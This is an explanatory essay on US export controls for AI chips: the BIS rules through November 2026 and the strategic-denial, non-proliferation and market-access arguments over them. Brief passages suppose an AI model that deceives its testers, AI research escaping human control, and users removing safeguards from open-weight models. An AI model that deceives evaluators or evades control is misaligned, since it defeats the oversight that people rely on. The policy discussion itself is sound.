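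BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the regulations required a licence to export the fastest chips to any country, but BIS enforced this only for the riskier destinations and for companies with headquarters or parents in embargoed countries or Macau. This was roughly how the controls had worked in 2023. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, while the replacement was pending, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

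### The H20 and the H200

Direct sales to China followed a separate, less predictable course. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It computed slowly enough to escape the new limits but had a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. The December 2024 control applied to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still ship the H20.

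In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two, and that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. It expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and commitments. In July the company said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, with the H20 and the published limits still unchanged, President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

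Trump went further in December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations in January by moving the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, while keeping the presumption for faster chips.

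Besides the conditions on American supply and customer screening, an applicant must meet a limit on volume. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American data centres have received 400,000 of a chip, Chinese buyers can receive up to 200,000. Read literally, the rule allows no shipments of a chip that is sold only in China, as the A800 was.

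By early 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy an H200 under these conditions. It could also rent an H200 or a faster chip in a neighbouring country, which many in the industry believed required no licence.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the long-promised replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting late against one company suspected of diverting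 chips, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The rule gives the familiar reason that advanced AI could help embargoed countries with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order, but covers the same chips as before. Its main addition to the regulations is section 744.24, a worldwide end-use control on chips in data centres.

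Without section 744.24, a company selling H200 servers to a data centre in Norway would ordinarily need no licence, because Norway is not a risky destination. Under that section, the seller now has to find out who rents the computing power. The section covers tenants whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It therefore covers a Paris subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if all the subsidiary's staff are French.

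The seller then has to know how much computing power those tenants use. A licence is required once they have access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system, would exceed this. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence, although that allowance counted chips sold to a buyer rather than computing power available to tenants.

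Operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning sites with physical or digital connections that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must also combine the access of unrelated tenants. For example, if two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H200s in Norway, each has about 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million.

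The rule's preamble extends the control to cases where the seller knows that a tenant from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. A seller that wants to show it had no such knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the control through restructurings and spin-offs. A seller that lacks information about the customer checks is presumed to know, unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead.

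Holland & Knight read the ownership check as extending the definition of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. This reading would matter for a Singaporean start-up whose Chinese founder holds a minority of the shares but most of the votes.

No licence exception applies. The only exemption is a narrow one for commercial recommender systems, whose definition excludes systems that generate new content. A video app could use exempt chips to choose the next clip, but not to write captions for it. WilmerHale notes that American ownership does not exempt data centres abroad.

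The duties continue after delivery. If the Norwegian operator starts with European tenants and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs its permission, even though no chip has moved. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. For shipments made without a licence, the seller must tell the recipient about the requirement in advance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

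The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in Virginia, although the American government can monitor a provider there far more easily than one in Johor.

### Five countries, or six?

The rule also covers smuggling and foreign factories. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will move on to China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. Sellers that rely on the exemption for American-owned recipients must send BIS monthly reports. BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

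The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is older than the rule, although Holland & Knight also list the country as newly covered. Most other firms, including Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), do not list it, and the rule's summary and background name only the other five. Until July 2026, BIS had the UAE in a group it treated as risky. The July rule in the Federal Register moved the country to a favoured group but expressly kept the chip requirement, except for the UAE government and approved companies. The approved list includes eight American companies, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, whose approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

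The disagreement probably comes from how BIS drafted the two rules. In July it could keep the licence requirement for the fastest chips by continuing to enforce part of the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. Once it deleted the worldwide requirement in November, it would have had to add a separate provision for the UAE. That provision would be new, but an exporter's duty to get a licence would be the same as in October.

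BIS reduced the ways factories can rebut the presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. Their options now depend largely on where the designer is based. Israeli designers, for example, can no longer qualify through the general route and need BIS's individual approval, even though Israel is an American ally and the rule was aimed at China.

The rule also deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the allowance for small buyers and the programme for pre-approved data centres. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

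### Can BIS regulate rented computing power?

ECRA lets BIS control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out computing power is a service. BIS treated such rentals as outside the regulations in 2009 and 2014, which is one reason WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for parts of the November rule.

Some parts of the rule seem to have a firmer legal basis than others. Requiring a licence to sell chips to a data centre based on how the data centre will use them looks like an ordinary end-use control. Treating a later change of tenants as a transfer is harder to justify, but the regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change of use.

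The hardest case is an operator that imported its chips lawfully and has served Chinese tenants from the start. If it provides them with a "significant" volume of computing power and wants to continue, the rule gives it 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. But nothing new has been shipped and no use has changed, and WilmerHale observe that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from. BIS may be able to apply pressure without such a prohibition, because most operators will want more American chips and BIS can restrict the next shipment.

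BIS also claims that the 2023 control always covered data centres rented mainly to a Chinese company, and has told violators to report themselves. This control has no minimum volume, so on BIS's reading it would cover a site with 600 H200s all rented to one Shanghai firm, even though that site falls below the new threshold. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says instead that American controls did not bar data centres from providing such remote access before November 2026.

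The history of the Remote Access Security Act makes BIS's claim harder to accept. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, which he told Congress the existing physical controls did not cover. BIS supported the bill, which WilmerHale take as a sign that the agency thought it needed new authority. The House passed it, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026. Unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Senators' own proposals include congressional review of chip licences for China and a requirement to track where chips go.

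The November rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it. On 1 December 2026, after the date set for the Trump–Xi meeting, Holland & Knight described it as in force. Trump has also spoken of restricting American companies' own data centres abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote on 27 November that it was unclear how his remarks might become policy.

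## The case for controls: keeping a lead, and keeping dangerous systems from spreading

People who want export controls on advanced AI give two main reasons, which match the two purposes of earlier regimes. The first is strategic denial, so that the United States and its allies reach smarter-than-human AI well ahead of China. The second is non-proliferation, so that as few people as possible, in any country, hold AI that could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Supporters often give both reasons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of American policy, says that the focus shifted from the misuse of AI in general to China around 2021 and 2022. Both reasons favour catching smugglers, but they lead to different rules on sales to allies, published models and American laboratories.

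### Strategic denial

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a leading advocate of denying China chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best, and some observers concluded that the chip controls had failed. Within days, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He developed the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). The argument has five premises.

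1. AI that outperforms the best humans would give the country that holds it decisive military and economic power. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times for every once that anyone else does. If one government controlled them, he thinks, a country without comparable AI could not defend itself, because good enough drones and cyberdefences would take equally good AI to build. He doubts that nuclear weapons would deter the attacker, whose AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. In June he suggested that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This depends on how quickly intelligence in a data centre turns into weapons and factories. Amodei accepts that the physical world may slow such a system down.

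2. An early lead could become permanent. If AI can design better AI, the country that first automates the work may pull further ahead with each generation. Amodei calls this a possibility, not a certainty, and it turns on whether the gains from automated research compound or soon level off. He doesn't regard parity as safe either, because he expects that China could put more of its talent, money and industry into military uses.

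3. Building such AI takes an enormous number of chips. Amodei's estimate in January 2025 was millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek's low costs seemed to contradict this. He answered that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was already falling, perhaps fourfold a year, and that developers spend the savings on better models. A company with $10 million that learns to train the same model for $5 million will usually still spend $10 million and get a stronger one. Chinese and American developers both benefit from such discoveries, so the side with more chips should stay ahead, provided that extra computing power keeps producing better models.

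4. The democracies control the supply of chips, and China can't make or smuggle enough in time. In 2026 Amodei put China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expected the decisive period to fall within those years. As for smuggling, he argued in 2025 that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. News reports credited DeepSeek with about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth roughly $1 billion. Some were models that the United States had not yet banned or that had probably shipped before a ban, and others had probably been smuggled. Whether he is right depends on how much computing power China can get from smuggling, foreign rentals and its own factories combined.

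5. It is better for democracies to hold this power than for the Chinese Communist Party to hold it. This is partly a value judgement. Amodei worries most about China because it combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, and because an AI police force would never refuse an order. But democracies come second on his list of dangers. AI tools need few operators, so a government could use them against its own citizens without winning over many soldiers or officials. The factual question is whether legal limits in democracies would hold under those conditions. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his 2025 essay less kindly, as a preference for living under all-powerful American-owned AI over the Chinese-owned kind.

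Amodei concludes that democracies should not sell China advanced chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. When the Trump administration moved to allow sales of the H200, he compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He says he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to keep the Chinese from benefiting from AI in science and medicine. But chip controls would limit both, since the same chip can help design drugs or drones. Under his plan, China would presumably have to get many of the benefits from products others develop.

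The case for controls also depends on when decisive AI arrives. Controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which might mature in 2035. That matters little if decisive AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2040, the United States may have used up its advantage too early.

People whose main fear is that AI will escape human control see export controls as a possible way to gain time. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. But he argues that withholding chips could slow the autocracies by a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. Suppose an American laboratory finds that its newest model deceives its testers, and needs six months to fix it. The laboratory could take that time and stay ahead if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead were two months. The delay helps only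 if companies use it for safety instead of racing one another, which Amodei wants domestic law to require.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, before any of these essays. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites it as an aggressive call to use superintelligence to seize a "strategic monopoly", its term for one state dominating all others. Amodei's aim is somewhat different. He wants a coalition of democracies that other countries can join, and he hopes the whole world eventually will. But he too wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain countries that stay out.

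Anthropic would gain commercially from the policy Amodei recommends. The policy would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, and Anthropic needs large numbers of advanced chips itself. The Decoder reports that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026, the same month as the latest essay. Quartz wrote of the January essay that Amodei delivered his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". But Anthropic has also given up some business over China. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that since September 2025 it had refused to serve any firm majority-owned by entities headquartered in China, wherever the firm operates. Outsiders can check most of the premises of Amodei's argument independently.

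### Non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the fullest statement of the second view. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They too have ties to the industry. The Daily Caller News Foundation notes that Hendrycks advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on safety. Their argument for guarding AI as governments guard the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also has five premises.

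1. Some AI capabilities would let a small group do damage that once took a state. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with an expert AI adviser could attempt an engineered pathogen instead. They single out expert-level virology, sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research, which could run beyond its operators' control. The factual question is how much a model adds to what a determined amateur could already do, since a correct set of instructions doesn't make someone competent in a laboratory.

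2. Defenders can't keep up with these particular attacks. The authors don't want to restrict every dual-use technology. They would let one spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but the harm it can do stays local, they call the question debatable. But a virus copies itself while scientists are still developing a vaccine, and power and water companies may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they can't shut down to fix them. The authors concede that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. So this premise could be true of biology and false of much of cybersecurity, and officials would have to judge each capability separately.

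3. Every additional holder adds risk, and one disaster may be enough. As an illustration, suppose each holder of a dangerous system has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident or on purpose. With five holders the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 5 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 63 per cent. Real holders are not alike, though, and some would use the system to strengthen defences. The premise needs evidence that spreading a capability puts it in the hands of careless or malicious people faster than it helps everyone else prepare.

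4. Governments can guard what a dangerous system is made from. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. A finished model's weights are also guardable at first, because they sit on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall them after publication. This works only while dangerous abilities need more computing power than a terrorist group can get unnoticed, and while developers can keep their weights from leaking.

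5. Rival powers have a common interest in keeping such systems from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because both were safer if nobody stole them. The authors hope that China will protect its AI chips for the same reason. That depends on whether Beijing sees the danger as they do and trusts Washington's motives for raising it.

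Under one proposal, sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence identifying the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. A buyer with a good record could get an exemption but would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering, and would verify that owners had destroyed obsolete chips.

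The paper proposes securing model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who believes that all AI should be public. It doesn't propose trying to stop the best foreign intelligence services, because that could take years, and removing Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, would send talent abroad. It also proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. When such a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer could check customers' identities and give a working virologist help that an anonymous user doesn't get. The paper presents these measures as a way to gain time for better defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, and not as a way to contain the technology forever.

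### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Much of this argument relies on a comparison with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are difficult to make, and both have peaceful uses that governments want to allow. Hendrycks and colleagues add that quantity matters for both, since more fissile material can give a bomb a larger yield and more computing power generally gives a better model. Inspectors can count both chips and fissile material, and a large AI data centre is hard to hide from satellites, as an enrichment plant can be.

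Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because engineers can build controls into them. A chip could estimate which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks. It could also require regular permission from a trusted authority to run, or connect only to approved chips so that a smuggler couldn't assemble a large cluster. The paper acknowledges that such features would reduce smuggling without ending it.

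In other respects the comparison is weaker:

- Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains too little of the explosive kind of uranium to make a bomb, and an inspector can measure the difference. Chips have no such civilian grade.
- Nobody can use uranium over the internet, but customers can rent chips that way.
- The amount of fissile material in a bomb is fairly stable, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. At Amodei's rough rate of fourfold a year, which includes gains from better hardware, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $25 million next year and about $6 million the year after.
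- A bomb contains its uranium, but a trained model can leave its chips behind. A thief who copies the weights skips the expensive training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

As AI models need fewer chips to reach a given capability, the case for non-proliferation weakens more than the case for denial. Amodei wants China's best model to be worse than America's, and that gap can persist because both countries benefit from the efficiency gains. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a pathogen, and the computing power required for that falls every year. Controls on chips alone could therefore keep a rival behind without stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

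Uranium is a poor analogy for AI model weights, because copying weights leaves the original in place. Weights have also been compared to sensitive weapons research, and their public release to the publication of a bioweapon "cookbook". That comparison seems closer, but it also means that inspectors can't confirm weights are secure by checking that nothing is missing.

### Where the two arguments conflict

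Suppose an American company wants to ship 100,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Poland. Amodei wants members of a democratic coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, so he would have reason to welcome the sale as a gain for the coalition. On the non-proliferation view, the data centre is another site to inspect, because even in a country friendly to the United States, an operator could rent the chips to a criminal group or be unable to protect the models it runs.

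The difference is clearer with China. If Beijing let inspectors count every advanced chip in the country and keep the chips from terrorists, non-proliferation advocates would have much of what they want. That would do almost nothing for strategic denial, because Amodei fears a well-guarded Chinese data centre under government control. CoCom and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty differed in the same way, because only the treaty let a buyer earn access by accepting inspections. Amodei's coalition also has conditions of entry, but China would have to give up AI-powered repression to meet them.

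Hendrycks and colleagues don't favour unrestricted sales to China. They criticise people who would sell chips to adversaries, and their example of smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China. They also want the United States to compete with China through chip manufacturing and military technology. But they would accept several responsible states having AI that can help make weapons, and they consider it dangerous for any state to try to be the only one.

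Strategic denial and non-proliferation are both reasons not to publish the weights of a frontier model that China can't match and terrorists could misuse. If China already has an equal model that it hasn't published, only non-proliferation is a strong reason. An American company that released its weights would then give Beijing little, and might win foreign users from Chinese developers, but it would also give terrorists a model they still lack. Strategic denial is the stronger reason to withhold a model that is very good at planning factories and supply lines but useless for biology, hacking or AI research, because a rival army might gain a great deal from it and terrorists would gain little.

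Hendrycks and colleagues say publishing model weights has clear benefits, including for safety research, and they don't oppose open-weight models in general. They want developers to test a model and weigh the risks before releasing it. They are concerned that users can remove a published model's safeguards, retrain it on dangerous material and discover abilities that the original tests missed.

The deepest disagreement is over how far the leading country should restrain its own laboratories. Under strategic denial, it can restrain them only as long as its rival doesn't catch up. Amodei wants considerable restraint within that limit. In June 2026 he proposed, among other measures, compulsory independent testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model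 that failed. He still wants democracies to move fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that trying to win in this way could itself cause the catastrophe. They expect China to fear an American bid for sole possession of superintelligence, both because it might succeed and because the AI might go out of control, and China could sabotage the project before it finished. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes possible sabotage ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on their power supply. If they are right, chip controls that work too well are dangerous, because the closer the United States comes to the lead Amodei wants, the more reason China has to attack. The argument depends on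 whether China could detect such a project in time and whether it would risk a war to stop it.

They also advise the leading country not to let AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement for now, because they think running the process at full speed would probably end in loss of control. They warn that a government that fears defeat might accept a risk above 10 per cent. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

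Amodei's position may move closer to theirs. In June 2026 he compared current frontier models with airplanes, which regulators test and can ground, and said that later systems might be more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon. He would then consider stricter rules than he now proposes. A government that treated such systems like nuclear material would have to limit which American companies could hold them, no matter how far behind China was.

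## The case against controls: lost markets, lost openness and the wrong target

Almost all critics of export controls on AI want fewer or different controls rather than none, but they disagree about why. Some American officials and executives want foreign countries to depend on American chips and think controls get in the way. Critics abroad often object to that dependence. A further objection is that even well-enforced controls do nothing about dangerous AI projects in the exporting country.

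### Lost markets

The best-known advocate of selling is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. In government it was David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI and had left the post by July 2026. Much of their argument also appears in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. It has five premises:

1. The technology with the most users wins. Sacks used app stores as his example in a radio interview of December 2025, published as Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025). Developers write for the platform with the most customers, and customers then choose the platform with the most software. Nvidia's platform is CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Sacks put the number of AI developers in China at several hundred thousand and wanted to keep them on CUDA, because those who switched to Huawei's tools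 would start writing software for Huawei's chips. He measures success by market share. According to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, he would say America had won if its technology made up about 80 per cent of the world's computing power in five years. The Action Plan's introduction, which Ernest Chiang has reproduced, starts from the same idea, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

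2. Customers who can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones or make their own. Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that banning all chip sales to China would push it to expand its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He had said in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthens them abroad.

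3. Chinese customers would pay for Huawei's expansion. Sacks calls China the second-largest chip market in the world. If Huawei has that market to itself, he expects it to grow large enough to export cheap chips everywhere. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, made the same point in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025): American sales cut Huawei's revenue, which slows its technical progress.

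4. China gains little from older chips. Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" chip, and the H20 before it, and said the United States should keep only leading chips from China. He conceded that people will always argue about where to draw the line. The H200 is far faster than the H20, so the label is a poor guide to what a buyer can do with the chip.

5. Friendly countries will not pass the chips on. Sacks dismissed fears about sales to the United Arab Emirates as "bogus", as reported by Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*. If Emirati data centres were serving China, he reasoned, Iran would not be bombing them. That is weak evidence, since Iran's choice of targets reveals little about who rents the chips inside. The premise may hold for the Emirates and fail in the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 over fears of diversion to China.

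The White House committed itself in the Action Plan to exporting the "full AI technology stack" (roughly chips, models and software) to any country willing to join an American alliance. The National Taxpayers Union's *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* quotes the plan's warning that failing to do so would be "an unforced error".

The same plan includes stricter enforcement of chip controls and an effort to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration capped the volume of H200 sales and attached other conditions to them. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists independent testing in the United States before export and a 25 per cent tariff on each shipment.

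Huang accepts some limits too. In December 2025 he said that American companies should get the best chips, the most chips and the first chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But he opposed selling China deliberately weakened versions, because he thought Chinese buyers would refuse them. A year later Nvidia went further. The Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that the company will require foreign firms that rent out AI computing power to use a tool that verifies where their Nvidia chips are. Nvidia also backed writing BIS's new rule on rented computing power into law, and said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips, and how many, may go to "countries of concern".

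Nvidia announced this the day before Huang faced questions in Congress. He had resigned earlier in November over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under US investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November with Trump's backing, saying senior levels of government had advised it that his return posed no security risk. It is hard to tell how far pressure, rather than conviction, explains Nvidia's new position.

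Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Sales under the new licences were far smaller, at $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter of 2026, or about 2 per cent of its revenue (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Nvidia then stopped those shipments without giving a reason. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years boosting profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims about China against other evidence.

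Supporters of controls mostly dispute the idea that China will let itself become dependent on American chips. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Americans can't get the Chinese "addicted" to these chips, because China will build its own industry whatever Washington does, and that selling it chips in the meantime just gives it a boost. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China's lack of advanced chips, and its inability to make them at scale, was the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI.

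Beijing's conduct supports at least part of this reply. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government was restricting purchases of some H200 products that Washington had licensed. Sacks had anticipated this in the December 2025 interview, when he said that Beijing understood his strategy and seemed likely to keep the chips out to help Huawei. If so, Beijing can admit American chips where its developers need them most and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, which is close to the opposite of what Sacks wanted. Easing the ban also seems not to have removed China's wish for its own chips. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from years of bans not to rely on American suppliers, and that one year of partial relaxation could not have changed that.

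How much revenue imported Nvidia chips would take from Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. If Chinese companies want two million AI chips next year and Huawei can make only 800,000, it will probably sell them all. Importing half a million H200s would then barely reduce its revenue and would add greatly to China's computing power. If Huawei could make all two million, many of the imports would replace its own sales, as Krishnan expects. The argument about software is stronger than the one about revenue, because even in a shortage, developers with Nvidia chips would have a reason to keep writing for CUDA.

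### Openness and dependence

A foreign government that ran its tax office on American chips and models would count towards Sacks's 80 per cent, but it might also worry that Washington would change its policy. Critics who argue from openness and fairness emphasise different parts of the following argument, and some, including Huang, don't accept all of it.

1. Controls on knowledge fall on people, including people who live in the United States. An AI company may employ researchers from dozens of countries, and under the deemed-export rule each non-exempt foreigner can count as a foreign destination. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did cover foreign nationals inside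 the country. An engineer on a work visa could therefore lose access to a model that she had helped to build, even if nobody suspected her of anything.

2. Controls on models burden developers who publish their weights more than those who don't. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can check customers and block some of them. A developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who will download it, so a rule about recipients can amount to a ban on publishing. In his statement to Congress, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, Huang argued that the freedom to build with AI should not belong to "a handful of companies". Nvidia has an interest here as well, since it sells the chips that run such models and owns Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. But many of the users are ordinary businesses. Axios' *Kimi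 K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) attributes their growing interest in open-weight models to cost, uncertainty about regulation and a wish for more control.

3. Countries without their own chip industry or leading AI developers have to accept the suppliers' terms. The Diffusion Rule's national allowances provoked a backlash from allies and partners, as CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recalls. Dropping the allowances did not end the dependence. In London, Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes a choice for middle powers between developing their own AI, which the plan implies is unrealistic, and taking American technology "with all its strings attached". A poorer country has less money to try the first option and less to bargain with if it takes the second.

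4. With smarter-than-human AI, this dependence would concentrate power to an unusual degree. A country that can't buy a particular machine tool can usually make do with a worse one. If the best scientific, military and administrative work came from AI systems that two governments and a few companies controlled, the countries left out would have no comparable substitute. Those in control could also use the systems against their own citizens, a danger that Amodei himself takes seriously.

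China's government also objects to the controls as unfair. Its Commerce Ministry said that the November 2026 rule undermined market rules and the international economic order, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Beijing's own restrictions on purchases of American chips weaken this complaint.

Supporters reply that publication is irreversible, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors would ban it for the most dangerous models. They also worry that users will remove safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, anyone willing to rent the computing power can already run a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, without its safeguards, although security researchers use such versions to find and study flaws.

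The reply to the argument about dependence is that controls did not create it. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and ending the licence requirements would not give Kenya a chip factory. Kenya might not get many chips either, if richer buyers outbid it. Open-weight models probably help more than ending the requirements would. Chatham House saw the Action Plan's support for these models as an opportunity for countries like Britain to build their own products on them.

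Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely if people can do a lot with a few copies of the model. Suppose a university has 100 chips and an AI company has a million. With identical weights, the company can still run 10,000 times as many copies. If a handful of copies is enough to do good research, defend a hospital's network or check the company's claims, open publication strongly protects against concentrated power. If results depend mainly on running millions of copies at once, as in Amodei's picture of a country of geniuses, access to chips matters much more than access to weights, and people worried about fairness should spend more of their effort on access to chips.

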